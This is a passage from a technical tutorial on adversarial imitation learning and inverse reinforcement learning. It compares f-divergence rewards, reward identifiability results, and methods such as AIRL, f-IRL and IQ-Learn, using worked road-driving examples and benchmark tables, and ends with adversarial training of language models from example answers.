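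$$D_f(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[T]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f^*(T)],\qquad f^*(t)=\max_u\,[ut-f(u)],$$

and the two sides are equal when $T=f'(u)$. Samples are enough to estimate both averages, so the learner can train a network $T$ to make the right side as large as possible. At the optimum, $f^*(T)=uf'(u)-f(u)$, which is the gradient reward again. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, called the algorithm that uses this reward f-MAX. An ordinary discriminator also works, since $D/(1-D)=u$ when $D$ is ideal.

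On the three-lane road, the expert's frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the learner's (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) give density ratios of (0.33, 0.50, 2.33). The table shows the resulting rewards, leaving out constants that are the same for every lane.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Reward | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $-\ln u$ | $\ln u$ | −1.10 | −0.69 | 0.85 |
| Jensen-Shannon (doubled) | $u\ln u-(u+1)\ln\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $\ln(1+u)$ | 0.29 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
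| Forward KL | $u\ln u$ | $u$ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.33 |
| Squared Hellinger (doubled) | $(\sqrt u-1)^2$ | $\sqrt u$ | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.53 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(u-1)$ | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

GAIL uses the Jensen-Shannon reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, and AIRL uses the reverse KL reward, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$. Total variation is also an integral probability metric, taken over functions with values between 0 and 1.

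In every row, a lane with a higher density ratio $u$ gets at least as high a reward. This is true of every f-divergence, because the derivative of $uf'(u)-f(u)$ is $uf''(u)$, which is never negative when $f$ is convex. Conversely, any reward that increases with $u$ is the gradient reward of some f-divergence. The divergences differ in how strongly the reward responds to $u$. The reverse KL reward is minus infinity where the expert never goes, while the Jensen-Shannon reward only falls to a finite minimum. The forward KL reward grows fastest where the learner goes much too rarely.

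### A reward with the right average and the wrong order

Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that f-MAX cannot minimise the forward KL divergence. Its reward is $u$, and the learner's average reward is $\sum\rho_\pi\,\rho_E/\rho_\pi=1$ for every policy, so they saw no signal to learn from. But the average stays at 1 only if the learner recomputes the reward after every policy change. If the reward stays fixed while 1% of trips move from the left lane to the right, the average rises from 1 to 1.02 and the forward KL divergence falls from 0.345 to 0.325.

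Their replacement, FAIRL, uses the reward $-u\ln u$, whose average over the learner's behaviour is the negative of the forward KL divergence. On the road, the rewards are (0.37, 0.35, −1.98), which average −0.345, but the expert's favourite lane gets the lowest reward. The slope of the average is wrong when the reward is held fixed, because this leaves out how the learner's frequencies change the ratio $u$. Moving 1% of trips from the right lane to the left raises the average of the fixed reward by 0.023 but also raises the divergence by 0.020.

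Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that FAIRL's reward has an odd shape. It is positive for behaviour that the learner slightly overuses compared with the expert, close to zero for heavily overused behaviour, and strongly negative for underused behaviour. They interpreted this as covering the expert's behaviour "from outwards to inwards", with the learner starting in places the expert rarely visits and gradually moving towards the expert's most common behaviour.

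The shape of the reward may be another reason why FAIRL can work at all. The reward $-u\ln u$ rises with $u$ until $u=1/e\approx0.37$, where an ideal discriminator outputs about 0.27. So as long as the discriminator easily recognises the learner, FAIRL gives the higher reward to the more expert-like of two actions. The order reverses only when the learner gets closer to the expert.

### Covering the expert's options or settling on one

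A learner with a flexible enough policy can bring any of these divergences to zero. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) studied learners whose policies are too limited to do this, like the one in the earlier parked lorry example.

Suppose the expert passes the lorry on the left on 49.5% of trips and on the right on 49.5%, and hits it on 1%. The learner can only choose between two policies, each with a single peak:

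| Learner's frequencies (left, lorry, right) | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left: 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.199 | 0.70 |
| Centred: 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.193 | 1.61 |

Minimising forward KL selects the centred policy, which hits the lorry on half of all trips. Forward KL penalises the learner most for almost never passing on the right, which the expert often does. This behaviour is called mode covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Minimising reverse KL selects the policy that keeps mostly to the left, and this behaviour is called mode seeking. Reverse KL penalises the learner heavily for doing what the expert almost never does, and lightly for omitting one of the expert's options.

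In this example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is nearly the same for each option but slightly lower for hitting the lorry. Ke and colleagues grouped it with forward KL as mode covering, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues described it as more mode seeking than the behavioural cloning objective. The example is consistent with both descriptions.

In experiments with one-step choices and small environments, Ke and colleagues found that learners minimising reverse KL chose one of the expert's options, while those minimising forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence chose actions between them. They argued that one good option is enough for many tasks. It is not enough if, for example, the learner has learned to pass a vehicle only on the left and a second vehicle blocks that side.

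Reverse KL is also harder to estimate from recordings. The sampled estimate is a lower bound on the divergence between state-action frequencies, which is itself at most the divergence between whole trajectories that Ke and colleagues wanted to minimise. If the learner can query the expert, it can avoid both bounds. The reverse KL divergence between trajectories equals the number of steps times the average reverse KL divergence between the learner's and expert's action distributions in the states the learner visits. The learner can collect expert labels in those states, as DAgger does, and minimise that average directly.

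### Why matching did better than cloning

Putting the algorithms in a common form allowed Ghasemipour and colleagues to ask why adversarial methods need so few demonstrations. They listed what each one minimises:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\Vert\,\pi)$ between action choices, averaged over the expert's states |
| DAgger | The same, averaged over all the states collected so far |
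| AIRL | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\Vert\,\rho_E)$ |
| GAIL | $D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)$, minus an entropy bonus |
| FAIRL | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\,\Vert\,\rho_\pi)$ |

Cloning differs from AIRL and GAIL in two ways. It matches actions but ignores how often the learner visits each state, and it uses the forward KL divergence. Each difference suggests a hypothesis. The first is that matching state frequencies helps because rewards in common tasks depend more on the state than on the action. The second is that mode seeking helps, particularly with little data, because a good trajectory is one that the expert would probably have produced.

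FAIRL was meant to separate them. The forward KL divergence between occupancy measures splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_E\,\|\,d_\pi)+\sum_s d_E(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The last term is the cloning objective, so FAIRL's stated objective uses the same direction of divergence as cloning and adds only a term for matching state frequencies. If FAIRL did as badly as cloning, the direction would be the cause.

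Ghasemipour and colleagues trained all three methods on four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping every twentieth step. With four demonstrations, the average returns were:

| Task | Cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

FAIRL and AIRL did about equally well, and both did far better than cloning. With 32 demonstrations, they also came close to DAgger, for which the expert labelled 8,000 states in each of 200 rounds. The paper concludes that matching state frequencies contributes most to their advantage over cloning, and that the experiment neither supported nor refuted the second hypothesis. Testing that hypothesis would require experts who do the task in several distinct ways.

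A small step on FAIRL's fixed reward does not reliably reduce the forward KL divergence, so FAIRL may not isolate the effect of the KL direction as cleanly as the table of objectives suggests. AIRL and FAIRL also practised in the environment, which matching state frequencies requires, while cloning did not. Orsini and colleagues provide independent evidence for the first hypothesis. They found that a discriminator that sees only states does almost as well as one that also sees actions.

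If state frequencies carry most of the information, a designer could specify them without an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried this with target distributions generated by a few lines of code. One simulated arm learned to trace a sine curve around an imaginary cylinder. Another learned to push an object towards a goal, though much less well than reinforcement learning with the task's own reward.

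### When the details matter as much as the divergence

FAIRL's good scores did not carry over to other comparisons. Orsini and colleagues trained 120,000 agents in a first round, where FAIRL's reward did so much worse than the others that they dropped it from the main experiment. They suspected that its exponential term, which can make the reward enormous, was the cause, and clipping the reward helped considerably. Ghasemipour and colleagues had also found FAIRL harder to tune. For each robot and number of demonstrations, they searched 16 settings per method, with reward scales from 64 to 256 for FAIRL and from 2 to 16 for AIRL.

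Among the remaining rewards, the best choice depended on who gave the demonstrations. When the expert was a trained program and the learner used absorbing states, AIRL's reward did best on every task. With human demonstrations, GAIL's $-\ln(1-D)$ did better. Orsini and colleagues suggested that this is because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, whereas reverse KL puts an infinite penalty on visiting a state that the expert never visits. The human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. The explanation is plausible, but they had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

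Observation normalisation, which rescales each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, often had a larger effect than the choice of reward function. It could greatly improve or reduce performance, and whether it worked better to compute the scale from the expert's data or the learner's depended on the task.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison includes an accidental control. They gave GAIL the AIRL reward to avoid survival and termination bias, so in theory their GAIL and AIRL minimise the same divergence. The main remaining difference is the structure of the discriminator. The table gives average returns.

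| Method | Reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\ln u$ | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | $\ln u$ | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | $-u\ln u$ | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |

On Hopper, the scores of the two methods with the same reward differ much more than those of AIRL and FAIRL. FAIRL scored highest of the three on every robot except HalfCheetah, where it scored lowest. Each score is an average of only five runs, and on HalfCheetah the runs of GAIL and AIRL varied by more than 500 points.

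In *BRAXLINES*, Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to match chosen state distributions and measured the energy distance that remained between the robots' distributions and the targets. A version of GAIL with the reward $\ln D$ plus a positive constant came closer than AIRL on HalfCheetah (0.52 against 1.45) and Ant (0.80 against 2.59), but AIRL came closer on Humanoid (1.12 against 1.79). They added constants to both rewards to keep them almost always positive, which encourages survival when episodes can end early.

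### Searching for a better reward function

If no divergence is best everywhere, a learner might use the data to choose one. *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains a third network, alongside the policy and the function $T$, to represent $f^*$. The network's structure keeps $f^*$ convex, and a shift after each update makes the divergence zero when the distributions match. The method looks for the divergence under which expert and learner currently differ most, on the grounds that this leaves the most room for improvement. On Walker, its policies earned 80 to 95% of the expert's return, compared with 30 to 70% for GAIL and a reverse KL method.

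The selection rule is questionable because neither condition fixes the scale of $f$. Multiplying $f$ by ten makes the divergence ten times as large without changing which policy minimises it. The method's choice therefore depends partly on the network and the training procedure.

The 2025 search in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* skipped divergences and looked for the reward function directly. It started from the rewards of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL and from $\ln D$. In each of ten generations, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received 20 pairs of reward functions with their scores and wrote a new function for each pair. The search trained a policy with every candidate on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and kept the ten best functions. After 200 candidates and three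 hours, the winner was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,\big[\tanh(x)+1\big],\qquad x=\ln u,\quad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

On the three-lane road, this gives rewards of (0.03, 0.07, 0.59), with almost nothing for the overused lanes compared with GAIL's reward. During training, most of the learner's log ratios $x$ lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that the paper associates with random behaviour. At −2, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value for a perfect match, while the new reward is less than 1% of its own. The distribution of log ratios also counts against FAIRL, whose reward falls as $x$ rises from −1 to 0.

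In the game used for the search, the new reward reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% relative to GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5%. A second search on the same game found functions of similar shape, and a search on Breakout found the same function, doubled, among its top five. By the rule derived above, the reward corresponds to a valid f-divergence, although the paper states that it does not. In terms of the density ratio $u$, the reward equals $u^3/[(1+u)(1+u^2)]$, which always increases with $u$. A small enough step on this reward therefore reduces an f-divergence if the discriminator is exact.

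The paper also tested the rewards of less common divergences on tasks that the search had not used. These are average scores, where 0 is a random policy and 1 the expert:

| Reward | Five robots, fixed episode length | Two games, variable episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered function | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Squared Hellinger, $\sqrt u-1$ | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| Wasserstein discriminator | 0.90 | 0.72 |
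| Total variation | 0.71 | −0.01 |

The squared Hellinger reward did as well as the discovered one on the robots but failed completely on the games. The likely cause is termination bias, because $\sqrt u-1$ is negative wherever the learner goes more often than the expert. Adding 1 would keep the reward positive without changing the divergence, so the lack of this constant may account for much of the discovered function's advantage over this reward.

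The exact shape still mattered in one direct test. On Space Invaders, the product of the two S-shaped factors did better than either factor alone, and $\sigma(x)$, which is the discriminator's output $D$, did worst. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains language models partly from human demonstrations, nevertheless uses $D$ as its reward and cites the fact that it stays between 0 and 1 as an advantage.

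Changing the discriminator's regulariser had at least as large an effect as changing the reward. With a gradient penalty, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes, the discovered function averaged 0.85 over three games and GAIL averaged 0.73. With spectral normalisation, they averaged 0.80 and 0.32. GAIL scored higher than the discovered function without a regulariser (0.85 against 0.80) and with an entropy bonus on the discriminator's output (0.73 against 0.61).

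## Recovering a reward that can be reused

The reward functions compared so far all depend on the density ratio $u$, so they become constant once the learner matches the expert, as GAIL's does. A kernel's witness function also becomes constant. On the three-lane road, a new learner that maximised a constant reward plus entropy would take each lane on a third of its trips.

The maximum entropy reward stays at (−2.30, −1.61, −0.36) whatever the learner currently does. A new learner that maximises this reward plus entropy reproduces the expert's frequencies of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

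Even a reward that depends only on the expert can fail when conditions change. Suppose a driver on a two-lane road gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the right lane and 0 in the left, with $\gamma=0.9$. Each action selects the lane for the next step. Under the soft Bellman equations, the driver selects the right lane 71% of the time from either lane. The reward $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)$, which is −0.34 for selecting right and −1.24 for selecting left, reproduces this policy exactly.

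A new learner drives a car with reversed controls, where selecting right moves the car left. Under the reward $\ln\pi_E$, the soft value of every state is zero whatever the dynamics, because the expert's action probabilities sum to 1. The learner therefore still selects right 71% of the time and spends 71% of its time in the left lane. Under the driver's true reward, it would learn to select left and spend 71% of its time in the right lane.

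### Separating the reward from the value of what follows

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. Their method, AIRL, looks for such a reward with the discriminator

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{\ell(s,a,s')}}{e^{\ell(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad \ell(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

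The discriminator $D$ takes the learner's action probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ as a known number, and training adjusts two networks, a state reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$. The loop is otherwise the same as GAIL's, and the policy reward is $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, which equals $\ell-\ln\pi$. When the learner matches the expert, the policy reward is zero, but $\ell$ equals $\ln\pi_E$.

Finn and colleagues had proposed a discriminator of this form for whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues' implementation of it overfitted easily and worked only on the simplest of their benchmark tasks, so AIRL classifies single steps instead.

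With only one network for $\ell$, AIRL would return $\ln\pi_E$, the reward that failed in the reversed car. The split into $g$ and $h$ helps because, when actions have certain outcomes and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state,

$$\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

On the two-lane road, the soft values are 12.41 on the left and 13.41 on the right. Moving right from the left lane gives $0+0.9\times13.41-12.41=-0.34$, as before. The networks can reproduce this value by setting $g=r$ and $h=V$.

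Could they also reproduce it with a different $g$? Setting the two expressions for $\ln\pi_E$ equal and rearranging gives

$$\big[g(s)-h(s)\big]-\big[r(s)-V(s)\big]=\gamma\big[V(s')-h(s')\big].$$

The left side does not depend on $s'$, so $V-h$ has the same value in every state that can follow $s$. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, $V-h$ is constant. Then $g-r$ is constant too, so AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant.

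The linking condition fails on a map where junctions and road segments strictly alternate. Adding $c$ to the reward of every junction and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the reward of every segment leaves all behaviour unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the condition is both necessary and sufficient when outcomes are deterministic. When outcomes are random, the condition may not be sufficient. For example, if a driver has only one available action, random transitions may link all the states, but watching the driver reveals nothing about the reward. The paper extends the result to random outcomes where each state offers at least as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible next states.

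### A moved wall and a damaged robot

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In one test, they moved the wall in a small maze so that it blocked the demonstrated path. In the other, they shrank and disabled two legs of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. The table gives average scores over five runs.

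| What the new environment receives | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward on states | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory discriminator, reward on states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked nearly as well as the true one. The damaged Ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, but reached only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. With rewards on states and actions, the learner kept trying to copy the expert's original movements. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused these environments and also found that a learned reward can guide a new policy under changed dynamics.

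Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one, while the expert scored 1,811. The theorem also doesn't cover rewards that depend on actions, such as a driver's dislike of hard braking.

### Using the gap to adjust a lasting reward

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) keeps the gap and the reward separate. In the previous section, the learner maximised the gradient reward $G(u)=uf'(u)-f(u)$ directly and recomputed it after each step. f-IRL uses $G$ only to update a reward $r_\theta(s)$, a network with parameters $\theta$ that remains after training.

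Let $d_\theta$ be the state frequencies of the maximum entropy policy for the current reward, and let $u(s)=d_E(s)/d_\theta(s)$ be the density ratio for states alone. Ni and colleagues derived the exact gradient of the divergence:

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(d_E\,\|\,d_\theta)=-\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\tau}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}G\big(u(s_t)\big),\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big).$$

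The covariance is over the policy's own $T$-step trajectories, and $\alpha$ is the entropy weight. Descending this gradient raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more often than the learner.

On the three-lane road, let the state be the chosen lane, with one reward per lane and $T=\alpha=1$. The covariance for each lane is then the learner's frequency there times the amount by which $G$ exceeds its average. For a learner at (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), forward KL changes the rewards in the direction (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), which is the maximum entropy gradient. Reverse KL gives (−0.22, −0.14, 0.36). Both stop at the maximum entropy reward. The reward stops changing there but does not go flat, because $G$ is constant and the covariance is zero once $u$ reaches 1 everywhere.

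The full algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a maximum entropy policy on the current reward and record its trajectories.
2. Estimate $u$ with a discriminator that sees only states.
3. Take a gradient step on $r_\theta$, and repeat.

Early in training, the learner may be so far from the expert that its trajectories give little guidance. Ni and colleagues therefore included expert trajectories in the covariance, which biases the gradient until learner and expert match. A designer can also specify the desired state frequencies instead of giving demonstrations. For reverse KL, the frequencies need not sum to 1, because multiplying them by a constant only adds a constant to $G$, which does not change the covariance.

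With one demonstration, Ni and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, in the original environments. The policies reached the following shares of the expert's return:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, average of three divergences | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

Maximum entropy IRL does about as well here, so the benefit seems to come more from fitting a lasting reward than from the choice of divergence. The damaged Ant results also suggest this, with scores of 145.5 for maximum entropy IRL, 141.1 for f-IRL and 130.3 for AIRL. However, the comparison between these three scores is imperfect. The AIRL score is identical to the one in the 2017 paper, and the score listed for GAIL, −29.9, is that paper's maze score, not its Ant score.

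When Ni and colleagues ran AIRL, the policy it trained alongside the reward reached 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and at most 1% on the other three robots, even after extensive tuning. They had replaced the original policy optimiser, TRPO, with soft actor-critic, which may account for part of the failure. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later examined how well AIRL's disentangled rewards work with different policy optimisers.

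Ni and colleagues also argued that AIRL only approximates a forward KL divergence between trajectories, because its gradient relies on biased sampling weights. Ghasemipour and colleagues had derived a reverse KL divergence between occupancy measures, but for a version of AIRL that learns only a policy.

### Reading the reward off the action values

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest between reward and policy by learning a single function, the soft action value $Q(s,a)$. Once $Q$ is given, the soft Bellman equations determine the soft value $V$ and the policy $\pi_Q=e^{Q-V}$, and rearranging them gives the reward:

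$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Ho and Ermon's search over rewards and policies then becomes a search over $Q$ alone. With a penalty of weight $c$ on squared rewards, the objective is

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[r_Q-c\,r_Q^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The last term is the reward and entropy that the policy $\pi_Q$ earns. The objective is concave in $Q$, so training does not need an alternating game, which could make it unstable. With continuous actions, the sum over actions that defines $V$ is usually intractable, so a second network has to approximate the policy.

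The dynamics affect the solution only through the penalty. The average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over any policy's occupancy measure is $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$. If we substitute this into the objective and set $c=0$, the objective becomes the average of $Q-V=\ln\pi_Q$ on the expert's data, which is the log-likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises. Garg and colleagues noted that their version for fixed recordings resembles a regularised form of cloning.

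On the three-lane road, $c=0$ gives the maximum entropy reward. With $c=0.1$ the learned reward is (−1.27, −0.67, 0.37), and the policy's frequencies are (0.125, 0.227, 0.648), slightly more even than the expert's.

With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on all five simulated robots in the comparison:

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
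| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The Humanoid result is hard to interpret, since Dadashi and colleagues warned that a robot can score 5,000 on this task by standing. On Hopper, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

A high correlation in the training environment does not mean the reward will transfer. On the two-lane road, suppose trips start in each lane as often as the expert uses it. With a very small penalty, IQ-Learn assigns about 0.45 to being in the right lane and 0.50 to selecting it. In the car with reversed controls, these preferences almost cancel, and a new learner spends 48% of its time in the right lane. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and can't simply be moved to a new environment. They also describe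 a version that learns a reward on states alone, without the expert's actions.

### When the reward is unique

For a noisily optimal expert, Cao and colleagues showed exactly which rewards fit. If the learner knows the expert's policy, the dynamics and the discount factor, choose any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward then produces the expert's policy and has $v$ as its soft value function:

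$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

With 100 states and five actions, a reward has 500 entries. The policy determines only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The remaining 100 are the values of $v$, one for each state. In the two-lane example, setting $v=0$ gives the reward $\ln\pi_E$, and setting $v$ to the true soft values gives the true reward.

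If the environment stays the same, there is no need to find $v$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all these rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor do not change. The logarithm of a cloned policy is therefore a sufficient reward for comparing policies in that environment.

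To predict behaviour elsewhere, the learner can watch a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor. On the two-lane road, every reward that fits consists of an amount $p$ for being in the right lane and an amount $q$ for selecting it, plus a constant. The log-odds of selecting right are $q+\gamma p$. The first driver, with $\gamma=0.9$, gives $q+0.9p=0.9$. If a less patient driver, with $\gamma=0.5$, selects right 62% of the time, then $q+0.5p=0.5$. The only solution to both equations is $p=1$ and $q=0$, which is the true reward.

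Watching the same driver in the car with reversed controls would also work, because the odds there give $q-0.9p$. In general, a second environment determines the reward up to a constant unless both environments leave the same ambiguity. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this failure as potential shaping in which one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward.

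The environments also need to differ enough for the available data. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one of the measured log odds would change $p$ by 1, which is as large as its true value. Cao and colleagues therefore stress that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies cause only small errors in the reward.

A known deadline can replace the second environment. If nothing after the last step earns a reward, the driver's final choice depends only on $q$, while earlier choices also depend on $p$. Cao and colleagues proved that how choices change as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward does not change over time and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied visits to the states.

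Economists often use an anchor instead. They assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for a firm that stays out of a market. *Deep PQR* (2020) argues that this is often more realistic than AIRL's assumptions of a state-only reward and certain outcomes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor to a known average,

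$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=b(s),$$

where $\mu$ is any chosen policy and $b$ is a known function. In medicine, for example, $\mu$ could be standard care and $b$ its average recorded outcome for each type of patient.

This condition makes the reward unique. The learner first estimates $\ln\pi_E$ with an ordinary classifier. It then uses regression to find the action values $Q^\mu$ of following $\mu$ when each step pays $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)-b(s)$. The recovered reward is

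$$r(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,a')+b(s).$$

In the paper's experiments, this method recovered rewards more accurately than Deep PQR, which needs a lot of data on one anchor action. It also stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. The model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, but the choice of anchor affects its predictions. Suppose an analyst assumes that selecting left earns zero from either lane, when it actually earns 1 from the right lane because the reward is for being in that lane. The method then returns $p=0$ and $q=0.9$, which fits the recordings perfectly but sends the car with reversed controls to the left lane. Even with a correct anchor, the recovered reward may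 differ from the expert's if the expert does not choose in the way the model assumes.

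## Rewards from example answers for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the current text with that token added to the end, so the learner knows the dynamics exactly and can practise without a robot or a simulator. Since any reward usually arrives only at the end, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole answer as a single action.

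Every state has only one possible history, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Matching the expert's occupancy measure therefore means matching the expert's distribution over complete answers. Because of the same structure, example answers don't determine how an answer's total reward divides among its tokens. AIRL's uniqueness result needs chains of states with shared predecessors, but in text, states share a predecessor only when they extend the same passage by different next tokens.

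### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to train a model on example answers. It raises the probability of each reference token, given the prompt $x$ and the reference tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning with log loss, and the token terms add up to the log probability of the whole answer $y$:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

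SFT therefore minimises the forward KL divergence over whole answers, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))$, for the same reason that maximum entropy IRL minimises this divergence over trajectories.

Real models do not bring this divergence to zero, so it matters that SFT trains the model only on the expert's text, while in use the model continues its own. Braverman and colleagues (2019), cited in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), measured how uncertain models are about each successive token they generate. For a perfect model this uncertainty would stay level, but in practice it rises as the text gets longer, even for models that predict human text well. Training on the model's own outputs addresses this mismatch, as DAgger does for driving.

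It can also supply reasoning that the examples lack. Many current models write a reasoning trace $z$ before the answer, while most reference answers come without one. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is then a sum over every possible trace,

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z\pi(z\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid q,z),$$

which nobody can compute. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum. The model samples a trace and an answer, and a reward for the answer also reinforces the trace that led to it.

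Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes this reward from an automatic check, such as unit tests for code. Most of the work below optimises the reward with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers for each prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. No such check exists for a literature review or a poem, so researchers have used the discriminator of GAIL instead.

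### Five adversarial methods

The methods differ mainly in what data they need and whether they still use a check for correctness. In some of them, the discriminator is called a critic or a judge.

| Method | Examples required | Reward for an answer | Check for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | A stronger model's responses | Discriminator's score | None |
| RARO | Expert answers | Critic's verdict on a pair of answers | None |
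| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning traces and answers | Critic's scores for tokens | Agreement with the expert's final answer |
| VARL | Human answers | Discriminator's probability times a verifier | Verifier |
| RAL | Reference answers | Judge's probability | None |

GAD, which Ye and colleagues published in 2025, trains a student model against a discriminator that distinguishes the student's responses from a teacher's. It does not need the teacher's token probabilities, so the teacher can be a proprietary model that returns only text, but it must already be good at the task.

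Cai and colleagues derived their method, RARO, from the likelihood of expert answers. Suppose the policy maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then $\pi(a\mid q)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$, and the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters is

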